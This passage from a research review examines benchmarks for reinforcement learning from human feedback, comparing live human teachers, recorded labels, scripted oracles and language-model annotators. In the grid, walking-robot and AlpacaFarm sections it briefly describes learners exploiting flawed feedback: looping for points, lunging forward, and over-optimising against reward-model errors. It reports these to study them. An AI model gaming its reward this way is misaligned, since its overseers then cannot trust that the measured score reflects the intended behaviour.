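The researchers tried to teach the robot five behaviours, and COACH learned each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but neither of the two that built on earlier lessons, such as driving back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. However, the trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately used diminishing returns and differential feedback, which COACH was designed for. The robot tests show that COACH can work outside a simulation, but not how it compares with TAMER when ordinary people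 teach.

### Delays in human feedback

A rating usually arrives 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event it refers to. The TurtleBot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it chose 6 to 24 more actions before the rating arrived. COACH applied each rating to the action the robot had chosen six steps earlier, while TAMER spread it over all the actions from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier.

COACH also keeps a fading memory of earlier actions, called an eligibility trace, so one rating can affect several of them. For an ordinary reward of +1, an action's weight in this memory falls to about 20% of its initial value after one second. For the strongest reward, +4, the weight is still above 80% after a minute, so a trainer can reward a long sequence of actions after it ends.

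The right delay also depends on the setting. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) adapted COACH to learn Minecraft tasks from screen images, with 10 to 15 minutes of real-time feedback. A delay of just over one second worked for their trainers, much as in GUIDE's maze games. A benchmark that stored real-time ratings would therefore have to record when each one arrived so that later users could match it to the right action.

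### The argument for adaptive teachers in benchmarks

The case for including teachers who adapt has three premises:

1. People's answers depend on how the learner has been behaving.
2. Methods differ in how well they learn from such answers.
3. Recorded feedback and ordinary scripted oracles do not adapt to the learner in this way.

If all three premises hold, a benchmark based on records or ordinary oracles can't rank methods on how well they handle adaptive teachers. The virtual-dog experiment supports the first premise for ratings of single steps.

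The best evidence for the second is a simulation by MacGlashan and colleagues. The learner had to cross an 8-by-5 grid to a goal worth 5 points, and lost a point for each forbidden square it entered. A program gave one of three kinds of feedback: the task's own reward, a fixed rating for each action, or the action's advantage under the learner's current policy. The researchers tested each kind of feedback with COACH, TAMER and Q-learning, running each combination 99 times. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that treats feedback as reward and tries to maximize it.

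| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Poor, but reasonable with an eligibility trace |
| Fixed rating of each action | Poor | Slightly better than COACH | Good |
| Advantage | Mostly poor; 14% of runs still failing after 100 episodes | Very poor at first; 29% of runs never improved | Best |

TAMER slightly outperformed COACH when the ratings were fixed, but COACH did better when the ratings adapted to the learner. A benchmark's ranking of these two methods would therefore depend on whether its teacher adapts.

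Q-learning did badly with fixed ratings because it learned to loop. Each correct step earned 1 point and stepping back carried no penalty, so the learner could collect points forever by stepping back and forth. At the experiment's discount of 0.99 per step, looping is worth about 50 points, compared with about 12 for walking to the goal. A person would presumably stop praising the forward step after seeing the learner repeat the loop a few times, but recorded feedback or a fixed program would keep rewarding it.

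Later results complicate the ranking. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) compared similar algorithms on a 10-by-10 grid, with ten runs each. Q-learning did well with all three kinds of feedback, including advantages. TAMER again had difficulty with advantages, but the researchers explain that it might sometimes succeed because it never stops updating its predictions and the best action always has the highest advantage, as every row of the table of advantages shows. TAMER goes wrong when it mixes ratings from different rows, so its performance probably depends on how quickly it replaces old ratings.

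They also found that COACH ignores the discount on later rewards, so it can settle on an inferior policy if the teacher gives the task's reward or marks each action right or wrong. For example, suppose one route gives 4 points now and 10 a step later, while another gives 10 now. If later rewards count for less than 60% of immediate ones, the second route is better, but COACH learns to take the first. Their modified version, E-COACH, provably converges with all three kinds of feedback. A benchmark would need several kinds of teacher to test whether an algorithm can learn from different kinds of feedback.

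Evidence from people also supports this but is less specific. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues describe work by Pilarski and colleagues (2011), who treated a trainer's ratings as ordinary reward. The learner found useful policies when the ratings were consistent and worse ones when they weren't. But ratings can be inconsistent without depending on the learner's policy. The experiments with COACH also all come from overlapping teams, and Michael Littman is an author each time. The second premise is probably true, but independent comparisons with ordinary trainers would make it much more certain.

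The third premise is clearest for recorded ratings. If a dataset pooled the three groups' ratings of the dog's step in equal numbers and left out what each dog had done before, a reward model would learn an average of about −6. This would be too low for a dog that had been bad and too high for the other two. The dataset could also include each learner's recent behaviour, but it would then need ratings of the same action after many different histories.

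A similar problem can arise within a single training run. To save human effort, the algorithm of Arumugam and colleagues stores stretches of rated behaviour and trains on them repeatedly. It gives each old action this weight:

weight = probability of taking the action now / probability of taking it then

A teacher might praise the middle action when the learner takes it half the time. If the learner now takes it only 5% of the time, the old praise counts for a tenth as much, but it still pushes the learner towards an action that the teacher might now punish.

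Two of B-Pref's six scripted teachers, Skip and Equal, adjust their feedback to the learner's progress. As the learner improves, they may decline to choose between clips that they would once have ranked, but they never reverse a preference the way people did with the dog. The other four teachers take no account of the learner's progress.

### Whether comparisons are steadier than ratings

The virtual-dog experiment used ratings, while most benchmarks use preference comparisons. There is a good reason to expect comparisons to be steadier. If two actions start from the same situation, subtracting one advantage from the other cancels V:

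A(s, a) − A(s, b) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

In the example, when the learner usually takes the worst action, the best action has an advantage of +10 and the middle action has +5. When the learner usually takes the best action, these advantages fall to 0 and −5. The difference is 5 in both cases, so by the Bradley-Terry formula the teacher picks the best action over the middle one more than 99% of the time, even though the middle action's rating changes sign.

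The two V terms don't cancel if the clips start in different situations, as B-Pref's can. The Q values can also change as the learner improves, because they depend on what it does after the action. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* analyses this second case, using a risky action that succeeds only if the learner then behaves well. Suppose success is worth 10, failure −10 and a safe action 0. The risky action is then worth 6 on average for a learner that succeeds 80% of the time, and −2 for one that succeeds 40% of the time. A teacher who knew the learner's success rate would choose the risky action more than 99% of the time for the first learner and 12% of the time for the second.

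In the paper's human study, people's beliefs about an agent affected their preferences, so their comparisons could plausibly shift during training. But the paper leaves open which policy people have in mind. They might imagine the learner as it behaves now, similar systems they have seen before, or the best that such a learner could become. Only the first would have to change as the learner improves. If people imagine the best it could become, a recorded comparison might stay valid throughout training.

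The paper also argues, roughly, that teachers should judge each action by what they believe the learner will be able to do after training. In its simulations, teachers who assumed a perfect learner often produced worse policies. The most useful answer to the same pair of clips may therefore differ between a strong learner and a weak one, but a shared dataset gives both the same answer.

Feedback on language models should change least when people compare two complete answers to the same prompt. Both answers have the same starting point and nothing comes after them, so the advantage model predicts no change as the learner improves. Feedback could still change when a language model works through a long task, because a teacher who judges unfinished work has to guess how well the model will continue. No one seems to have run the virtual-dog experiment with comparisons, for either robots or language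 models. It would be simple to run. One group would watch a learner improve, another would watch it stay the same and a third would watch it get worse, and then all three would compare the same two clips.

### Oracles that return advantages

A programmer can also make a scripted oracle adapt. In MacGlashan and colleagues' grid simulation, the program calculated each advantage from the task's reward and the learner's current policy. Benchmarks could include such an oracle today, since it takes few resources to run, is repeatable, and is enough to show that TAMER can fail with an adaptive teacher.

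The program reads the learner's policy directly, but a person has to estimate it from what the learner does. In the earlier example with three actions worth 0, 5 and 10, if the learner has just switched from the worst action to the best, the program sets V to 10 and rates the middle action −5. A person who judges by the last ten attempts, eight with the worst action and two with the best, estimates V at 2 and rates the middle action +3. The two teachers therefore give opposite feedback on the same action, even though they use the same formula and have the same goal.

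The programmer therefore has to decide how people keep track of a learner: how many attempts they remember, how quickly they notice a change, and whether they hold on to an early judgment such as "bad dog". MacGlashan and colleagues leave this question to future research. Eight years later, *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) reports that researchers have paid more attention to how agents learn from feedback than to how users can tell whether their feedback improved a policy.

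The learner's design also affects how easily people can follow its behaviour. Arumugam and colleagues made their agent always take its most probable action instead of sampling from its policy, because trainers found mixed behaviour hard to interpret. An oracle with direct access to the policy doesn't need to interpret behaviour, so tests that use one can't show that one learner is easier for people to follow than another.

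People gave the virtual dog that was alright throughout an average rating of −18.3, whereas an advantage oracle would have given it 0. In COACH, a rating of 0 leaves the policy unchanged and a negative rating makes the action less likely, so a method could behave quite differently with people than with the oracle. A benchmark could run several adaptive oracles with different assumptions and check whether the ranking of methods stays the same. If it changes, experiments with people would be needed to decide which ranking to trust.

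### Fatigue and changing standards

People's answers can also change for reasons unrelated to the learner. They may get tired, become stricter or change their minds about what they want. These causes are worth telling apart because they call for different responses. The earlier answers are probably more reliable if the teacher has become tired, and the later ones if the teacher has adapted to a better learner or changed goals.

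There is little evidence on fatigue. Trainers in several older studies gave less feedback over time, including the users of a chat-room agent mentioned by MacGlashan and colleagues, but this could be fatigue or diminishing returns. Researchers often try to avoid fatigue instead of measuring it. *CRED* (2026), which trained robots on people's choices between pairs of trajectories, asked each participant for six comparisons per task and limited the study to three methods to prevent fatigue. These limits are sensible for comparing methods, but six comparisons per task would reveal little about how people answer after several hundred.

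A teacher's goals may be unsettled from the start. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* cites research suggesting that people can form preferences while answering questions about them, and that anchoring and question order can affect their choices. In that case, a teacher's first and hundredth answers may reflect different goals even if the learner hasn't changed. The short time windows in *Pref-GUIDE* help when a trainer becomes stricter, but they can't correct a comparison if the trainer now prefers the other option.

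Teachers also differ in what they mean when they give no feedback. Loftin and colleagues (2016), whose work Zhang, Torabi and colleagues summarise, found that some trainers mainly reward correct actions and ignore mistakes, while others mainly punish. Silence therefore suggests a mistake if the trainer mainly rewards, and approval if the trainer mainly punishes. A trainer who uses diminishing returns may shift from the first kind towards the second.

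*Policy Shaping with Human Teachers* tested the effect of silence with 26 people who gave feedback on a game like Pac-Man. The usefulness of their feedback depended on the instructions they received and on how the algorithm interpreted silence. If a dataset stores only the ratings, later users have to guess what a teacher's silence meant. Storing the instructions and the learner's progress would help, although neither would show how the same person would have responded to a different learner.

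## Do people and simulated teachers lead to the same results?

People get tired, adapt to the learner and stay silent for reasons of their own, and a program does so only if somebody writes it in. For a benchmark, this matters only if it changes the conclusions that researchers draw. A result from a simulated teacher can hold for people in three senses:

- **Same answers:** a person and the program respond alike to the same behaviour.
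- **Same performance:** a learner becomes equally good whichever of them teaches it.
- **Same ranking:** the method that does best with the program also does best with people.

Anyone deploying a learner trained on simulated feedback needs it to perform as it would if trained on human feedback. A researcher choosing a method to use with people later needs only for simulated and human feedback to rank the methods in the same order. Agreement between simulated and human answers is the easiest to measure because no learner has to be trained, but it is a poor predictor of whether performance or rankings will match.

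### How one kind of agreement can hold without another

Suppose a person and a program each compare 100 pairs of clips of a walking robot. If they disagree on 30 pairs, but the two clips in each of those pairs are almost equally good, a learner may do equally well with either teacher. Now suppose they disagree on just two pairs, the only ones in which a robot throws itself forward and falls. The program picks the robot that travelled farther, and the person picks the one that stayed up. The two teachers agree on 98% of the pairs, but a learner trained on the program's answers may learn to throw itself forward.

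Performance and ranking can also come apart:

| Teacher | Method A | Method B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 80 | 70 | 75 |
| People, case 1 | 60 | 50 | 55 |
| People, case 2 | 70 | 80 | 75 |

In case 1, both methods do much worse with people than with the program, but A still wins. In case 2, the average is the same with both teachers, but a different method wins with people. Testing only one method with both teachers can't show whether the ranking of methods changes.

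Most robot studies score every learner with the task's reward function, which the scripted oracle also uses to compute its answers. If people prefer a slower but steadier walk and the robot learns one, its score goes down. A lower score with human labels can therefore mean either that people taught badly or that they wanted a different behavior.

### A Pac-Man oracle that knew one way to win

*Policy Shaping with Human Teachers* compared feedback from 26 volunteers and an oracle on the same actions. The researchers recorded videos of themselves playing a game like Pac-Man. The volunteers watched these and pressed one key for correct actions and another for bad ones. To build the oracle, the researchers trained an ordinary reinforcement learning agent until it always won. The oracle approved an action if this agent would have taken it and disapproved otherwise, but gave no answer if that situation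 and action had never come up in the agent's training.

The learner treated the feedback as evidence of whether an action was right:

P(action is good) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

Δ is the number of approvals minus the number of disapprovals, and C is the assumed chance that any one response is correct, here 0.7. One approval gives an action a probability of 70%, two give it 84%, and one disapproval gives it 30%. The learner multiplied this probability by the one based on its own experience, then rescaled the results to add up to 1.

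Every learner eventually mastered the game, so the score is the average over the first 1,000 games, which rewards fast learning.

| Source of feedback | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Oracle | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instruction about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People, told that silence counts as approval | 447 | 371 |
| People, told that silence counts as disapproval | 459 | 410 |

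The oracle raised the score by 18 points on both board 2 and board 3. People who had no instruction about silence raised it by 36 points on board 2 and 59 on board 3. The published margins of error are too narrow because they were calculated as if each volunteer's 30 training runs were independent. With only 26 independent data points, the margins would be at most about 6 points on board 2 and 23 on board 3. People's lead over the oracle, 18 points on board 2 and 41 on board 3, is larger than these margins.

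The researchers had expected the oracle to do better. Its answers showed that it disapproved of actions that would also have won the game but were not part of its single strategy. People approved of several strategies. A program that approved every winning move would not have this fault, so the result is evidence only against this oracle. B-Pref's teachers, for example, compare total rewards without favouring a particular strategy.

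Instructions mattered as much as the choice of teacher. Telling people that silence would count as approval cut their lead over the oracle to 3 points on board 2 and eliminated it on board 3. A lab that used this wording would have reported that people and the oracle teach equally well.

### Preference Transformer and the scripted teacher's built-in advantage

In *Preference Transformer*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) report the most informative comparison on simulated robots. They trained three kinds of reward model on labels from people and on labels from a script that always picked the clip with more reward. They then used an offline algorithm, IQL, to train a policy with each reward model.

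The simplest of the three reward models scores each moment of a clip separately and adds up the scores. The second, an LSTM, also takes earlier moments into account. The third, Preference Transformer, does so as well and gives each moment a weight:

R(clip) = sum over steps t of w_t × r_t

Suppose a robot scores 1 at each of nine steps and 0 at the tenth, when it falls, while a slower robot scores 0.8 at every step. If all steps have equal weight, the robot that fell wins with a weighted average of 0.9 to 0.8. If the fall gets half the total weight, its average drops to 0.5 and it loses. People tend to weight a fall heavily, as in the second case.

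Kim and colleagues labelled between 100 and 1,000 pairs of clips per dataset themselves. They report that their labels often differed from the script's on every group of tasks. In one pair, the script rated a four-legged robot higher because it had come closer to its goal, but the robot was lying on its back and the person preferred the other one. Kim and colleagues warn that results from scripted teachers can be misleading and call for a new benchmark.

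The table gives average scores over four datasets in each group, with eight runs per dataset.

| Tasks | Labels | Simple model | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | Script | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| | People | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Hopper and Walker2d | Script | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 |
| | People | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | Script | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 |
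| | People | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

Whether human and simulated labels lead to the same performance depends on the method. The simple model did worse with human labels on all three groups, by 17 points on Hopper and Walker2d. Preference Transformer's scores never differed by more than 4 points between the two kinds of labels.

A likely reason is that the script chooses between clips by adding up the reward at each step, and the simple model is built on the assumption that teachers do the same. The script's labels therefore suit this model by design, unlike people's. On Hopper and Walker2d, Preference Transformer beat the simple model by 21 points with human labels but by only half a point with the script's, so a researcher who used only the script might have dropped it.

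The three models rank the same with people and with the script in the maze and on the robot arm. On Hopper and Walker2d, the LSTM comes first with the script and Preference Transformer comes first with people. This reversal depends on a single Hopper dataset, where the LSTM scored 86 with the script and 39 with people, while Preference Transformer scored 39 with the script and 69 with people. Without that dataset, Preference Transformer comes first with both teachers. Scores on that dataset varied widely between runs, but the reversal is about three times its standard error, so it is probably not just due to the choice of random seeds, though it rests on only 100 comparisons.

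Kim and colleagues scored all the policies with the tasks' own rewards. They also had people judge some of the trained robots, but only to compare the reward models. Nobody judged whether a robot taught by the script looked better or worse than one taught by people.

### Two further studies with the same human labels

*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* introduces DPPO, a method that makes the policy act more like the preferred clip in each pair and less like the rejected one. The researchers compared it with Preference Transformer followed by one of two offline algorithms, IQL or CQL. With human labels, the average scores on six walking and running datasets were 78.8 for DPPO, 67.8 for Preference Transformer with IQL and 62.2 for Preference Transformer with CQL.

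When the researchers switched from human to scripted labels, DPPO and the IQL version of Preference Transformer scored about the same as before, but the CQL version dropped sharply, even though the scripted labels always agreed with the reward function used for scoring. The CQL version was already in last place, so the ranking didn't change. The researchers conclude that human and scripted preferences shouldn't be treated as interchangeable. Both versions of Preference Transformer used the same kind of reward model, so the choice of offline algorithm alone can determine whether switching to scripted labels affects the score.

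Tests with very few labels give a more mixed picture. Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave VOTP, their method in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, only ten labelled pairs per dataset. VOTP uses a model pretrained on videos of everyday human activity to match unlabelled clips with similar labelled ones, and infers labels for thousands more pairs from these matches. The researchers ran it with both human and simulated teachers on seven datasets. They also trained policies with a reward of zero everywhere, which gives an idea of how much the labels contributed.

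| Dataset | Zero reward | Scripted labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-expert | 53.6 | 105.7 | 109.3 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 19.4 | 66.3 | 59.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 100.7 | 108.1 | 90.8 |
| Robot arm, average of four tasks | 51.4 | 67.6 | 67.2 |
| Average of all seven datasets | 54.2 | 78.6 | 75.5 |

The two Walker2d datasets account for the whole difference between the averages. On the medium-expert one, the learner did worse with human labels than with a reward of zero. Having only ten labels is a more likely explanation than people being bad at judging how a robot walks, because with 100 human comparisons on the same dataset, all three of Kim and colleagues' reward models scored between 108 and 110. When there are only ten labels, a single odd answer is a tenth of them, and VOTP can spread it to thousands of other pairs.

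On the robot arm, the near-identical scores are good evidence of agreement because both are well above the score for zero reward.

The average also leaves out the Hopper medium-replay dataset, on which the teachers seem to differ a lot. Luu and colleagues used only human labels for this dataset because scripted labels, even many of them, didn't work for the methods they compared. Kim and colleagues got the opposite result on the same dataset with their simple reward model, which scored 63 with scripted labels and 12 with human ones. Both teams used IQL, so which teacher looks better can apparently depend on details of how a laboratory sets up its reward model.

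These robot studies are also not fully independent, because the DPPO researchers and Luu's team both took their Hopper and Walker2d labels from Kim and colleagues. Much of the evidence about human teachers on these tasks therefore comes from a few robotics researchers who knew the goal and followed written rules. For the robot arm, Luu's team recruited four people from outside robotics, whose labels worked about as well as the script's.

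All of these comparisons used recorded human feedback. The Pac-Man researchers chose recordings because, if each volunteer had watched a different learner, a difference in the results could have come from what the learners happened to do. Using fixed clips shows whether it matters who gives the feedback, but not whether it matters that the teacher is live. In particular, it leaves out any change in people's standards as the learner improves, which the virtual-dog experiment found. Christiano and colleagues did train learners live with both people and a script, but they ran each experiment with people only once.

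### Simulated annotators for language models

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tested ranking directly. They created 13 simulated annotators by giving several of OpenAI's models different prompts that asked which of two answers was better. For training, they also reversed a random 25% of the choices to imitate people's inconsistency. A thousand simulated comparisons cost $6 for training and $12 for evaluation, compared with $300 from crowdworkers.

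Without the reversals, the simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another person. Reversing a quarter of the choices lowers the simulated annotators' agreement to about 58% (0.75 × 65% + 0.25 × 35%), but it doesn't change which answer they favour on average.

The researchers then trained the same methods twice, once on 10,000 simulated comparisons and once on 10,000 human ones. Simulated judges scored the models trained on simulated comparisons, and human judges scored those trained on human comparisons. A model's score is the share of 805 instructions on which the judges preferred its answer to that of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

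| Method | Trained and judged by simulation | Trained and judged by people |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1024 sampling | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration: training on the best of many answers | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Imitating 52,000 example answers | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Imitating 10,000 example answers | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME: imitating the winner of each pair | 36.6% | 37.9% |

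The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.98, where 1 means identical order. That figure includes four models that the researchers didn't train. Three of them, including GPT-4 and the original LLaMA, are easy to rank because they are clearly better or worse than the rest. The fourth, ChatGPT, swapped places with PPO between the two rankings. For the six models in the table, the correlation is 0.94, which corresponds to one swap between adjacent models.

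The swapped pair are the two models that only imitated example answers. The other four methods learned from feedback, and their order is the same with people as in simulation. Two random orders of four methods would match one time in 24, so this is encouraging but limited evidence. Two more methods did badly in simulation, but the researchers never tried them with human feedback, so the comparison can't show whether simulation was right about them.

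The methods ranked in the same order, with PPO first, whether they were trained on simulated or human feedback, but the resulting models did not perform equally well. Human judges gave the PPO model trained in simulation a win rate of only 43%, about the same as the 44% it had before training, while PPO trained on human comparisons reached 55%. Dubois and colleagues intend researchers to choose a method in simulation and then collect human feedback to train the final model.

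A single GPT-4 prompt without added noise gave the reverse pattern. The best such prompt agreed with the human majority 68% of the time, more than the 13 annotators together, and PPO trained on GPT-4's choices won 50% of comparisons judged by people. But when GPT-4 alone was both teacher and judge, best-of-1024 sampling scored much better than PPO, whereas people had ranked PPO higher.

The difference seems to come from noise. With human feedback, more optimisation against the reward model improved the answers up to a point and then made them worse, because the policy began to exploit the reward model's errors. The noisy simulated annotators reproduced this decline, but GPT-4 alone did not. Dubois and colleagues found that one annotator's choice differed from the majority of three 35% of the time for people, 43% for the noisy simulated annotators and 10% for GPT-4. A researcher who relied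 on GPT-4 alone would have concluded that it was safe to optimise for much longer than is safe with human labels.

The human side of the comparison was fairly uniform, since the researchers hired only crowdworkers who agreed with them on more than 70% of test questions, and the instructions were simple requests with a single reply. People and simulated annotators also both preferred longer answers. This shared bias helps the two rankings agree, but it is not evidence that the top method writes better answers. All the trained models started from a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, which is small and old by current standards.

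### Simulated customers

Two studies from 2026 compared language models with people in the role of customers talking to an AI agent, rather than teachers. The agents did not learn from feedback in either study, so the results are only indirect evidence about simulated teachers.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2026) used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles airline and shop customers. Normally a language model plays the customer, and a program checks whether the agent left the company's database in the right state. The researchers had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators, using the same agent throughout.

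The simulators were wordier and more polite. With GPT-4o as the customer, 1% of messages were short and 49% were polite, compared with 29% and 15% for people. Simulators also gave more details at once and seldom complained. To measure such differences, the researchers compared how often simulators and people did each thing:

similarity = 100 × 2 × (smaller rate) / (sum of both rates)

For short messages, this gives 100 × 2 × 1 / 30, or about 7 out of 100. An overall index averages six scores: four for behaviour, one for how often the agent succeeded and one for how the customer rated the agent. One group of people scored 92.7 when compared with the others, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

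The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and more with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. But a simulator's unnatural behaviour didn't always distort the success rate. GPT-4o scored only 31.5 for communication style, compared with 87.4 for people. Yet with tasks grouped by difficulty, the agent's success rate with GPT-4o differed from its rate with people by an average of 9.6 percentage points, not much more than the 8.1 points between different groups of people.

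The researchers tried to improve the simulator by prompting it with a customer description based on their own findings. In a test on 50 tasks with GPT-5-mini, some habits became more human, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. They recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then checking with people on a smaller set of tasks that the ranking of agents holds. Their own study couldn't check this because people talked to only one agent.

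The participants in that study were acting out an assigned goal, so they had little reason to lose interest. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) instead studied conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. Of the 2,790 conversations, 793 ended in a payment. Chen gave a language model a conversation up to a certain point and had it write the customer's next message. Another model then rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

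In 374 conversations, the simulated messages averaged 0.09 points too high for customers who later bought and 0.40 too high for those who didn't. Among non-buyers, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. The customer was considering a purchase in 21.9% of real messages and 40.1% of simulated ones. For example, a real customer might write "Busy" where the simulated one would ask about the price.

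Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient. The average error over all customers almost disappeared, but the simulated messages were 0.10 too high for non-buyers and 0.19 too low for buyers. Chen concludes that the simulator learned to act uninterested without learning which customers should be.

This conclusion is weaker than it looks, because even a perfect simulator would show such a gap. Suppose two customers have had identical conversations so far, but one is about to write an interested message (3) and later buys, while the other is about to refuse (0) and never buys. A simulator that sees only the conversation can at best write each kind of message half the time, for an average of 1.5. That average is 1.5 too high for the non-buyer and 1.5 too low for the buyer, an error that no simulator could avoid from the conversation alone.

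Comparing messages by what the agent had just done gives stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on knowing who will buy later. After a sales pitch, 45.3% of real customers' messages showed them considering a purchase, compared with 75.2% of simulated customers' messages. After a neutral question, the figures were 3.5% and 4.7%. The simulator therefore overstated customers' interest mainly after sales pitches.

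A simulated teacher that is equally generous to everything does no harm in preference comparisons, because the extra points cancel out in the Bradley-Terry formula, but one that is too generous to one kind of behaviour can change which behaviour wins. Chen predicts that an agent rewarded whenever a customer seems interested would pitch more if trained on the simulated customers than if trained on real ones, but did not train an agent to test this.

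The ratings that Zhou and colleagues collected after each conversation are closer to feedback. On scales with three to five options, GPT-5.1 rated the agent 1.11 points higher than people did on how human it seemed and 0.83 points higher on whether the customer would use it again. It rated the agent slightly lower than people did on completing the task. A learner trained on GPT-5.1's ratings would get too little criticism of its manner but roughly accurate feedback on its results. The study's success rates don't carry over to learning from feedback in the same way, because they depend on how customers behave in a conversation, not on how they judge it.

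Zhou and colleagues also found that people judged the agent successful in 71% of the τ-bench conversations that the benchmark's scoring program had marked as failures. Some of these people may not have known the company's rules, and later audits found errors in the benchmark. Still, even a check as concrete as whether a database is correct can differ greatly from users' judgments, and a scripted oracle built on that check would differ just as much.

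### What predicts agreement

Results from people and simulated teachers seem to agree most closely on tasks with a clear outcome, such as whether a robot arm lifts a cube. On arm tasks, changing the teacher moved the average score by less than 5 points for every method that Kim et al. and Luu et al. tried. The largest gaps came from walking and maze tasks, where people also care about falls and posture. This fits the idea that a script works when its reward function covers what people look at, but no study has tested this directly, for instance by adding a penalty for falling to the script and repeating the comparison.

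The results also depend on the method's assumptions. A reward model that scores moments separately and adds up the scores has an advantage when the script does the same, so a scripted benchmark is least trustworthy when it compares such a model with a more flexible one. The algorithm that trains the policy is a less reliable guide to how results will differ. CQL was more sensitive than IQL to the source of the labels in both the DPPO study and Uni-RLHF, but it did worse with scripted labels in one study and worse with human labels in the other.

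How often simulated teachers agree with people is a weaker predictor of whether they rank methods the same way. GPT-4 matched people's answers better than the noisy annotators did, but its ranking of the methods was less like people's. In the maze, Kim and colleagues often disagreed with the script, yet the three reward models came out in the same order. The ranking seems to depend more on where the disagreements fall and whether the simulated teacher is about as inconsistent as people are.

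People and simulated judges can disagree even when the simulation shows a wide gap between two methods. In AlpacaFarm's simulation, ChatGPT beat PPO by almost 15 percentage points, but people slightly preferred PPO once it had trained on human comparisons. Researchers had also told ChatGPT to keep its answers short, which hurt it with judges who liked long ones.

Evidence is scarcest on whether human and simulated teachers rank methods the same way. Only three of these studies trained several methods with both kinds of teacher. Preference Transformer compared three reward models, the DPPO study compared three methods, and AlpacaFarm compared four feedback methods. Counting Preference Transformer's three groups of tasks separately, the best method overall differed between human and simulated teachers in one of five comparisons. None of the five used a live human teacher.

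## Cost and reproducibility across laboratories

Cost is probably one reason those comparisons lack live teachers. Live teachers have to give their feedback again for every run, and it takes several runs to get a result that another laboratory can repeat. The amount a laboratory spends therefore partly determines how repeatable its result is.

### A budget for one comparison

The figures in this budget are an illustration. A laboratory compares two algorithms on four tasks. It trains each algorithm on each task with ten seeds, and each run takes 2.5 hours of teaching, which is what BASALT's rules allowed per task:

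2 algorithms × 4 tasks × 10 seeds × 2.5 hours = 200 hours

At $20 an hour, the teaching costs $4,000. That covers one setting of each algorithm, but researchers usually try several before they report a result. Testing 20 settings of each algorithm in the same way takes 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work, and costs $80,000. The laboratory could save money by trying each setting with a single seed, but its choice of setting would then depend more on luck.

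A recorded dataset costs far less. With 2,000 comparisons per task, as in Uni-RLHF, the four tasks need 8,000. At ten seconds each, people can answer them in 22 hours for about $440. All 1,600 runs can use the same answers, and so can every later laboratory. A scripted oracle's labels are free once somebody has written the reward function. Language-model annotators cost more than a scripted oracle but less than people, as AlpacaFarm's prices showed.

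The number of labels a method needs can be a poor measure of the human time it takes. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that researchers who use synthetic feedback often compare methods by label count, even though some questions take people longer to answer. Suppose method A needs 500 answers at ten seconds each and method B needs 700 at five seconds each. A looks more efficient by label count, but it takes about 83 minutes of human time, compared with about 58 for B.

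### Costs outside the wage bill

Recruiting people takes effort, and some of them drop out. *InterPReT* (2026), in which people with little experience of AI taught an agent to drive, recruited 39 participants through flyers and a volunteer pool. Four did not finish, and the study excluded one more because of an extreme result. At that rate, a laboratory that needs ten teachers would need to recruit eleven or twelve. Participants received $18 on average, so payments to the remaining 34 came to only about $600.

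University researchers usually need an ethics board's approval to study people. Shah and colleagues had approval from UC Berkeley to collect demonstrations and judgements for BASALT. A laboratory that only runs a scripted oracle can skip this step.

A laboratory also needs someone who can build the interface and run such a study. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Human Assistance*, Taylor, Nissen and colleagues (2021) note that few machine learning researchers have much experience running experiments with people, and that gaining it takes time. They released HIPPO Gym, free software that lets people teach agents in standard simulations through a web page. A laboratory that uses it avoids most of the web programming but still has to find the teachers and write their instructions.

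Teachers may have to wait while the learner trains. Rahtz (2018), in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, reports that a Pong learner took about ten hours to train. If a ten-hour run needs a teacher for 2.5 hours spread across it, the laboratory must either pay for 7.5 hours of waiting or find people who will keep coming back. Paying for the wait would raise the budgeted $4,000 to $16,000.

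Even without waiting, people need more time than the clips last. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, showed crowdworkers 200 three-second clips, or ten minutes of video. The session took 29 minutes on average, including the consent form and instructions.

Higher pay doesn't seem to substitute for more people. Kaufmann and colleagues cite research in which better wages increased the amount of labelling but not its quality, and several studies in which bonuses for good work made no difference to quality.

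### Replicability and reproducibility

Shah and colleagues call a result replicable if it gives the same numbers again and reproducible if it gives a consistent conclusion. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) instead defines reproducibility as getting the same results from the same code, data and settings, which is closer to Shah and colleagues' replicability.

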